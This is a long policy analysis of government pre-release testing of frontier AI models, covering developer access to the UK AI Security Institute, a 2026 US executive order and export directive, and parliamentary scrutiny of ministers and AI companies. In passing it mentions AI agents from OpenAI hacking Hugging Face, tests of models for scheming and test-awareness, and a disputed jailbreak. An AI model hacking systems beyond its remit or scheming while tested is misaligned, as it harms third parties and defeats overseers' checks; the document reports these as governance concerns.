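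Testing an open-weight model after release can still help those defenders, but it cannot make the model safer. Outside findings can influence what the model can do only if they reach the developer before it publishes the weights.

### Models that staff use before release

Even an institute that receives a model two weeks before launch may have missed most of the model's internal deployment. A test scheduled around release won't happen at all if the developer never releases the model.

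Governments knew about this gap before they wrote the Seoul commitments. *Responsible capability scaling*, guidance that the British government published in 2023, warned that even developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the system leaks, is stolen or "causes harm during internal deployment". It recommended assessing risks before developing new models as well as before deploying them. Yet the only firm deadline the Seoul text sets for an assessment is deployment, which companies usually take to mean release.

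According to its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google assesses risk throughout development but ties its specific tests for critical capabilities to "the first external deployment" of a new model. Later versions are assessed again if they have meaningful new capabilities. The 2025 framework's regular testing and low alert thresholds could in principle give some protection before then, since they are meant to ensure that no model built between two rounds of tests is dangerous. That works only while capabilities grow smoothly, because a sudden jump would appear first in a model that only Google's staff were using.

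Other companies claim their models were tested earlier. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished all their safety tests of Grok 4 before broad internal deployment, and Z.ai said the same about outside tests of GLM-4.6 for scheming, hacking and awareness of being tested. OpenAI reported the opposite for GPT-5. If all three answers are accurate, outside testing before broad internal deployment is feasible, at least for companies whose models are somewhat behind the frontier.

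An institute could close much of the gap by asking for access when a company first gives a model to a large part of its staff. "Broad internal deployment" would need a definition, perhaps a number of users or the point at which the model starts writing code for its successor. The company would also have to tell the institute that the model existed. That is a lot to ask, because the existence of an unreleased model is often among a developer's most valuable secrets, and none of the published memoranda provides for such disclosure.

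### How other companies compare

Complaints about late access began well before Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The Bletchley statement did not require them to give this access, so the report is better evidence of what officials expected than of a broken promise. It does suggest that early access was uncommon in AISI's first six months.

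The 2025 record on publishing safety information was also poor. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published a safety report 22 days later, the same gap that Google left in the spring. It published no such report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. By the end of August, xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July.

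OpenAI's "not a frontier model" is an excuse similar to Google's "experimental", but it has more basis in the text of the Seoul commitments, which apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that publishes safety reports for its best model can reasonably treat a weaker one differently. Google, however, was defending its handling of a model that it advertised as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

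The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison covers one recent model from each of eight companies. The institute's researchers compared published documents and the companies' survey answers with the standard for outside testing in the European Union's code of practice. They recorded who tested each model, how long the testers had and how independent they were.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Finished before broad internal use? |
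|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state academy | Not stated | Yes, for three risk areas |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | – | – |
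| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – | – |

Five of the eight companies described some outside testing, and three named the testers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI named AISI. The other three companies, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, described none. All three have published models with open weights, which give developers the least chance to correct a mistake after release.

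The comparison on this indicator gives no scores, which is probably wise, because a score would hide how uncertain some of the figures are. A ranking by length of access would put xAI first because of a survey answer in which it did not name the testers. Google's three to five weeks are listed as access "for pre-deployment", but the version tested was the 05-06 preview, which the public could use from 6 May. The figure counts as pre-deployment access only if testers had the preview before then, or if Google was again not counting a public preview as deployment.

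The comparison also measures the companies against European rules, which are stricter about outside testing than the Seoul text, so a poor result doesn't establish that a company broke its Seoul promises. METR's count of published safety frameworks measures compliance more directly. But it covers the promise that is easiest to verify, and a company could publish an excellent framework and then ignore it.

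Scores built on public documents tend to reward disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly, while one that writes well about superficial tests may score higher than it deserves. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched an auditing organisation called AVERI to deal with this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's founding argument, that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that information would include the date Google sent the model to AISI, which neither has made public.

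## When the United States asked to test first

Google decided for itself when to give AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by September 2026 the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. The White House had no licensing law for AI models, but it had a voluntary testing scheme, export controls and a lot of other business with the companies.

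### The June executive order

The voluntary scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 2 June. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting leading AI executives.

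A model becomes a "covered frontier model" under the scheme if its cyber abilities pass a threshold, and its abilities in other areas, such as biology, don't count. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, using a classified testing process and consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether a model is covered, and outsiders can't check the answer. NIST has only a consulting role, although CAISI, which is part of NIST, had announced agreements with three more developers a month earlier.

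Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The government therefore gets the model before even a limited release to a few customers, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls a "preview of the preview". Thirty days is a maximum, so sharing a model for one afternoon would still fit the wording. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

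All of this is voluntary. The order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, permit or "preclearance". But this disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact.

The order doesn't mention allied governments. If AISI counts as a "trusted partner", the scheme gives it access after the US government. If it doesn't, the order gives developers no reason to withhold models from AISI.

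### The directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used one of its existing powers ten days later. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company withdrew both models from all customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish everyone's nationality.

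According to RUSI, the justification was partly that the technology was essential to national security. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about a jailbreak that adversaries might be able to exploit.

Testing before release had not protected Anthropic from a dispute over a jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch and had found no universal jailbreak. The disputed jailbreak may have been narrower, or someone may have found it after the launch.

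As worded, the directive would also have shut out AISI's foreign staff, who must be nearly all of its employees. Kelly (2026) describes the restrictions as temporary in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and AISI was using Mythos 5 in its cyber tests by 25 July. But other developers had seen that one cabinet secretary could, with a letter, take a new model off the market within days of its launch.

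### Who got new models first

Two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. A source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI agreed and that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

There is better evidence for this request than for most of what followed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a leaked memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI had told the government so. This suggests that the plan wasn't the company's own. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a similar directive can't fully explain why OpenAI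 cooperated.

*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* covers a briefing in which OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary scheme did not yet exist at that point. Companies were already making concessions before anyone had written the framework.

In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the companies had previously made that choice themselves. Anthropic had selected partners for its cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House insisted that taking part was voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an official's reply that decisions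 on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

These accounts can be reconciled, because a company can keep the formal right to choose its partners and still never choose one that officials would dislike. In any case, the June order provides for joint selection. A better test of whether the arrangement was voluntary would be a case in which a company went ahead with a partner the White House had opposed and suffered no consequences.

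The administration met the companies on 4 August to finalise the review process, three days after the order's deadline. Officials planned to review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, which relied on people familiar with the private meeting. The order contains no such limit. The exclusion is strange for a policy about hacking, because developers cannot withdraw open-weight models once they have released them.

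### Mythos 5.1 and the request to wait

That summer, AISI's position still looked strong. Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners".

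Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested. Either the White House had not yet asked OpenAI to wait, or American testers had finished early enough for AISI to test it too before the release.

AISI could still test Anthropic's new model as any other customer could, through the generally available Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). However, Fable's safeguards block some tasks in cybersecurity and biology.

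The likely reason for the refusal emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior administration official explained the policy to Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

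Both governments confirmed the request, which is good evidence that it happened because they had different interests in it. The evidence that it caused the Mythos 5.1 decision is weaker. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states that it did, but public accounts date the request only to September, and Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so the request may have come after the release. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after AISI's July incident, but a general pause would not explain why it gave similar American organisations access to Mythos 5.1, as the Financial Times reported. Government pressure seems the better explanation, especially given Anthropic's remark about coordinating with Washington.

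It is also unclear which other models AISI missed. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering these models, which would make Opus 5.5 the second model Anthropic had withheld in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

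On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, according to Butcher, and included Google DeepMind among the companies that could again share unreleased models. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request may have covered more companies than Politico first reported. The Straits Times noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal.

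| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump creates the voluntary scheme | Published order |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick's letter, quoted by RUSI |
| Late June | White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Unnamed sources and Altman's leaked memo |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that officials are choosing who gets new models | Two unnamed people; an official disputed it |
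| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing | Anthropic announced the limited release; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | Politico reports the request to keep models from AISI | Unnamed US official; unnamed British official confirmed it |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | The newspaper's report, without immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies |

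Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. If the White House was responsible for the Mythos 5.1 decision, AISI's access was in doubt for at least 40 days.

### Should one government go first?

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes sense for models that are good at finding security holes, because whoever has one first gets a head start, which a defender can use to patch software and an attacker can use to break in. The June order also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, and a few weeks with an unreleased model would help that work a lot.

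American officials could also argue that every extra organisation with access is another place where spies might steal a model or a list of the flaws it found. They could have cited AISI's July incident, though there is no sign that they did so publicly.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials feared Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier AI. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and may face the same attackers once a model is released. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had already warned in July that foreign powers could cut off access to important technologies.

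Britain also had a good reply on security. AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, so its work protects American customers too. The risk of theft begins with the companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian that they do not have security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". Keeping AISI out would not fix that. An American official might still argue that weak security is a reason to give as few people as possible access to a model, but AISI's known tests mostly used access that the developers controlled.

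The Americans replied that Britain only had to wait. The senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that US review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is a little hard to reconcile with the need for a new request. It may mean only that American testers had always started first, which they could have done with Fable 5 and Astra while still leaving AISI time to test before release.

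How much testing time AISI loses by waiting depends on when the company plans to release the model. Suppose the model is ready 30 days before launch. If US officials take ten days, AISI has 20 left, which is more than many outside testers get. If they take all 30, AISI gets the model on launch day unless the company delays the release, and the company could lose customers by delaying.

The two institutes could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The American argument justifies a short head start on models with unusual hacking abilities, but not keeping a model from AISI until release, because by then customers, including some attackers, can use it too.

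### The models released after the reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. It is unclear whether AISI tested any of these models before release.

The reported reversal does not settle this, because the White House had only stopped objecting, and a company free to share a model can still decline. Later accounts add little, since Butcher, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and Reuters all relied on the Telegraph.

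Anthropic did allow some outside evaluation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2 among the contents of the system card, but this is not evidence that Anthropic had resumed sharing with the British government. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had also expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for Mythos, but these serve approved customers rather than government testers.

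### Why a request was enough

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models with AISI, while most other accounts call it a request. None of them mentions a legal instrument like the June directive. Anthropic still appears to have complied, and it had good reasons to. Its newest models had already been subject to export controls once, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March. RUSI noted that governments can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

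RUSI points out that companies also have reasons to cooperate, since they want government contracts and being a trusted partner can give them an advantage over competitors. It argues that developers are easier to pressure because each one negotiates its access terms separately. A company could cite a common standard when refusing an unusual demand, though the standard would not remove the pressure.

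Britain had no power to compel access, so it had much less to bargain with. When the two governments wanted incompatible things, an American company risked little by disappointing the British government but might lose a product launch if it disappointed its own. AISI's access therefore depended on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government, which was not a party to any of the British memoranda.

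A legal right to test would help only partly. The EU's AI Office already has this right, which gives a company a legal reason to turn down an informal American request. But the right would not release an American company from an export control directive, so the company could face two conflicting legal duties.

Britain recovered its access through diplomacy and may have to do so again. The two governments still disagree about regulation. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, while Narayan was preparing to argue the opposite in a speech the day after the Telegraph's report. He evidently still planned to criticise the companies after access was restored, but a minister who wants AISI to test the next model has some reason to be careful about criticising Washington.

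Some British companies want to reduce this dependence by building a domestic model. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". AISI could presumably test that model without asking the US government, but it would still need access to the American models that most people in Britain use.

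## How legislators question developers and ministers

The public learned from newspapers that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 and that the White House had asked American companies to hold back their models. Members of Parliament have formal ways to find such things out. Any MP can question ministers. Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that each follow one area of government, can also write to companies, hold hearings and publish reports. The US Congress works in much the same way, but its committees have a stronger power in reserve.

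| Instrument | Who can receive it | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Written or oral question in Parliament | Ministers | Another question |
| Letter from a select committee | Anyone | The chair publishes the exchange |
| Invitation to a select committee hearing | Anyone | A summons, if the person is in Britain and is not an MP or peer |
| Select committee report | The government | Criticism in a later report or debate |
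| Letter from a member of Congress | Anyone | Bad publicity |
| Subpoena from a congressional committee | People and companies within US jurisdiction | A lawsuit or criminal prosecution |

### Questions to ministers

Ministers have to reply to written questions, but their replies need not be useful. Under the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules for ministers, they should be as open as possible but may withhold information when disclosing it would not be in the public interest. The Speaker of the Commons does not rule on the quality of an answer. Written questions go to the government, so companies do not have to answer them.

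On 2 July 2025, three months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the technology secretary was asked, in a question about the model, what assessment he had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, replied five days later that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She also welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or say whether the government had made any assessment.

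The wording made it easy for Clark to describe the policy instead of answering, because "What assessment" asks for a judgement that a minister may not have formed. AISI was part of her department, so her officials could have looked up the day it received the model. If the question had asked for that date, she would have had to give it or visibly refuse. TIME, rather than Parliament, eventually got Google to admit that access had come after release.

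A much better question, dated 2 January 2026, noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment and asked whether AISI had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A yes or no for each company would have answered it, but Narayan gave none. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could use, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

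Neither answer supplied the missing fact, but Narayan's was more useful than Clark's because he openly refused and gave a reason that MPs can examine. That reason is fairly weak. OpenAI had already named AISI as one of the organisations that tested GPT-5 before release, so a question about that model would have been harder to decline. Ministers have also dropped the policy when it suited them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* carries a House of Lords exchange from the summer of 2026 in which a minister volunteered that AISI had been able to test both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told reporters that AISI had also tested that model before release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

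Secrecy about an unannounced model is reasonable, but it is much harder to justify for a model already on sale, and ministers seem willing to discuss such models when AISI got access to them. If they name only those models, MPs may start to take silence about a model as a hint that AISI did not get access, which is probably an unintended effect of the policy.

MPs who ask for a number can also get an uninformative answer. In answers published on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said in October 2025 that AISI had tested "over 30 models" since its foundation, and gave the same figure on 28 April 2026, although AISI had tested Claude Mythos that month. "Over 30" could mean 31 models or 60, and it combines tests done before release with tests done after. MPs would learn far more from an annual count of models tested before release, broken down by developer, and this would not identify any unreleased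 model.

Oral questions in the Commons chamber allow a quick follow-up, though usually only one. On 20 May 2026 a minister listed the laws that apply to AI and mentioned "some voluntary requirements on top of that". Westminster Brief records that Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, responded that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She may have been wrong to assume that AISI had analysed Grok before release. xAI was one of the four companies in the January question, and Narayan had declined to say whether AISI had seen its latest model before release.

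### Letters from committees

The chair of a select committee can write to anyone and ask any number of questions. Nobody is legally obliged to answer an ordinary letter, so the chair applies pressure mainly by setting a deadline and publishing the correspondence.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 about the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. She asked:

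- what the government thought the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework;
- what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether they were adequate;
- what ministers had discussed with developers about containing AI systems, and how confident they were in developers' pre-deployment evaluations;
- whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient, or was considering new legal requirements.

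Onwurah wanted a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. The rest of her letter concerned Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

Only one of the questions about the incident, the one on reporting requirements, has an answer that a reader could check against the law. A minister could answer the others with general reassurance. Onwurah did not ask the simple factual question of whether AISI had tested the models involved before OpenAI's staff began using them. The answer would have shown whether testing before release could have caught the problem.

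Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. His committee had asked for one in July, as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 7 September it wrote to de Zoete, AISI's director, complaining that nobody had confirmed the request until that week, almost two months later. AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and copied the letter to Narayan. De Zoete gave evidence in public five weeks later.

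On 16 September Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. He had evidently heard that the minister had sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. Narayan (2026) replied within a week that he had not sent them one "last week" but had published an article in The Times, and he enclosed a copy. The rest of his reply is general. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without ruling any out. Byrne had apparently asked about a particular document, so he got a definite answer on that point.

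Byrne's later exchange with Anthropic was more skilful. METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had redacted parts of the published report. Byrne asked the company for the full text. On 4 December Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, declined because the redacted material could help other developers move faster if it became public. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that Anthropic had a case against publication and asked to receive the full report in confidence by 11 December.

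This request is hard to refuse politely, because White objected to public disclosure and Byrne had removed that objection. If Anthropic still refuses, it will need a different reason, perhaps that it does not trust a committee of MPs to keep the material secret. That would be awkward to put in writing, but the worry might be reasonable, since the redacted passages are presumably worth a lot to a competitor.

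### Hearings

Hearings are better than letters for dealing with vague answers because legislators can immediately ask again. Narayan's appearances in 2026 show how much the follow-up questions matter.

On 25 February Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which British regulators could block the deployment of an AI system if someone had identified serious risks. According to the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan pointed to the conditions that a 2025 data law sets for automated decisions. In most other areas, he said, regulators check whether a product complies with the law after its release. Chakrabarti then suggested that Britain had no system of prior approval like the one for medicines, and Narayan replied by describing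 AISI's work with developers before release. He did not name a regulator that could block a frontier model, and a listener could reasonably conclude that there wasn't one.

Narayan had also received this question in writing on 2 January, when someone asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI thought the model posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. His answer, on Parallel Parliament, began with the government's optimism about how AI would transform people's lives.

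Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, got a much blunter reply on 8 July when he asked Narayan, "We cannot stop those models going out, can we?" Narayan said, "We cannot stop those models," and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

Maynard began by telling the minister, Narayan, that AISI had no legal authority to demand models and was therefore "not testing any of these models". AISI did lack that authority, but it was testing models, so Narayan could spend his answer correcting the error. He said Britain was the only country apart from the United States with pre-deployment access to closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Maynard then asked, "Is that all the models or some of the models?"

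Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but that AISI had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from the three companies. Six months earlier he had refused to tell Parliament whether OpenAI and Anthropic had shared their latest models. His new answer covered both companies, probably because a general claim about Britain's success was easier to give than a list. He could use "recent" and "core" to exclude some models, but the claim is specific enough for anyone to check against each later release. It stopped being true within eight weeks, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

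Maynard next said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was compressed. Narayan disputed that AISI "has not been able to evaluate the models" and offered to send the committee more detail. But Maynard had not quite said that, since an institute can evaluate a model and still run out of time. The committee would have learned more by asking how many days AISI had with each model.

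### The companies' hearing of 13 October

On 22 September 2026, the business committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to reflect its wider remit, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give evidence. Koopman (2026) described this as a summons in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*. But the committee called it an invitation in its own notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), so the companies could have declined without defying an order.

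The witnesses also knew roughly what to expect, because the notice listed possible questions three weeks in advance. Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require tests before release? Would they accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents? What would stop competition from causing a "race to the bottom in safety"? These questions make companies state a position on regulation, which is useful to a committee about to recommend regulation. They do not establish what a company has done, because a witness can sincerely support mandatory testing without saying whether the company gave AISI access to its last model.

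The first panel consisted of outside experts, some of whom had worked at the companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). They were Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. The order of the panels let MPs put the experts' claims straight to the companies, and the companies' answers to AISI and senior officials an hour later.

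Some of the first panel's evidence was dramatic but hard to check. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. The figure is one person's account of another's estimate, and no company document could confirm or refute it.

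Four companies then shared a panel scheduled for one hour. All four sent policy executives: Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. Policy executives know their company's position well, but they are unlikely to decide when to release a model. Larter was perhaps the best placed to discuss access, since he had co-written Google DeepMind's account of its research agreement with AISI.

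In its summary the next day, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that MPs had asked the four companies how they worked with AISI. The summary does not mention a new promise from any of them to share models before release. Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be, which at least suggests that the companies had not agreed on a common position beforehand.

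The firmest result came from the final panel, where de Zoete appeared with Cat Little, the top civil servant at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones from the business department. Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". He was describing a hearing he had chaired and was arguing for new rules, but his account is consistent with the letter Narayan had sent him three weeks earlier.

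Officials are also limited in what they can tell MPs because, under the government's long-standing guidance, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers. De Zoete could explain what AISI had tested, but he was not free to tell MPs that ministers should give AISI legal powers, even if he thought so.

### Questioning the prime minister

The Liaison Committee, made up mostly of the chairs of other select committees, questions the prime minister a few times a year. On 30 November Byrne asked Andy Burnham how he was thinking about defending Britain against AI-enabled attacks and against systems that advance faster than people can make them safe. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

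Burnham used this very open question to make an announcement. He read from de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, which had arrived the day before, and set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification and AI for good. He said that independent experts might work inside the AI companies to check whether the companies were managing risks properly. He added that public bodies and businesses had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Prime Minister's Office publicised his position the same afternoon in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), so he had clearly come prepared.

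In his second question, Byrne noted that Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence and asked whether the frontier companies would go along with the principles. Burnham confirmed that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and said that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. He did not address the redactions or say that any company had accepted independent verification. Four days later, Byrne was pursuing the report with Anthropic by letter.

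### What happened to the 2024 recommendation

Committees put their conclusions in reports, and the government normally has two months to respond. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) states this deadline at the top. The government has to respond but does not have to agree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, so a response is due in mid-January 2027.

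An earlier report shows that a sensible recommendation may achieve little. In May 2024 the science committee found that AISI could not get access to some developers' models for testing before deployment. Rowe reported that the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused. The committee was wrong to think that refusing broke the Bletchley agreement, but its recommendation did not depend on that, because a government can name a company that refused access whether or not the company had promised it.

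Rishi Sunak had already called an election, and the committee ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved within days. Labour took office in July. By January 2026 the government would not say which models AISI had received, which was close to the opposite of what the committee had wanted.

If companies expect to be named and criticized publicly for refusing access to one model, they might become less willing to discuss the next one. A compromise would be to publish the names after a fixed delay, perhaps three months after the model's release, when its existence would no longer be secret.

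The business committee is keeping its inquiry open indefinitely to try to avoid the fate of the 2024 report. It plans to track recommendations and commitments, return to unanswered questions and compare what companies and ministers tell it with independent evidence. This could be more valuable than another single hearing if someone keeps the tracking up to date.

### The power to summon

*Guardrails for growth* cites Standing Order 152 of the House of Commons as the main source of the committee's powers. The order allows committees like Byrne's to "send for persons, papers and records". They rarely have to use this power, because most people would rather accept an invitation than be summoned. In July 2011 Rupert and James Murdoch turned down the date a Commons committee had offered for a hearing on phone hacking. The committee summoned them, and both appeared within a week.

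A witness can still refuse, and a committee has no power to punish them. It has to report the matter to the whole House, which can find the person in contempt. The House last imposed a fine in 1666. In April 2019 MPs formally admonished Dominic Cummings for refusing to give evidence to an inquiry on disinformation, and less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

The power is weaker still against foreign companies, since a summons has no practical force outside Britain. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear before the disinformation inquiry in 2018, and sent other executives. The committee could only threaten to summon him the next time he entered the country. But it did obtain internal Facebook documents that November, when the founder of a small American software company brought them to London on a business trip. He had acquired them through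 a lawsuit in California, and he handed them over when the committee ordered him to.

So a committee's powers cover people and documents in Britain. It could summon British staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but not their chief executives in California. Google DeepMind is more exposed to a summons because Demis Hassabis and many of its researchers work in London. Anthropic gained a small and probably accidental advantage by choosing Lord Booth-Smith as its witness in October, because a Commons committee cannot compel a peer to attend. Byrne could summon White instead, but he would struggle to enforce an order for the full METR report if every copy were in the United States.

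### How Congress compares

A letter from a member of the US Congress has no more legal force than one from a British MP, but it can still be effective. On 22 July 2024, five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Sam Altman with questions about safety at OpenAI, including whether the company would commit to making its next foundation model available to US government agencies for testing before deployment.

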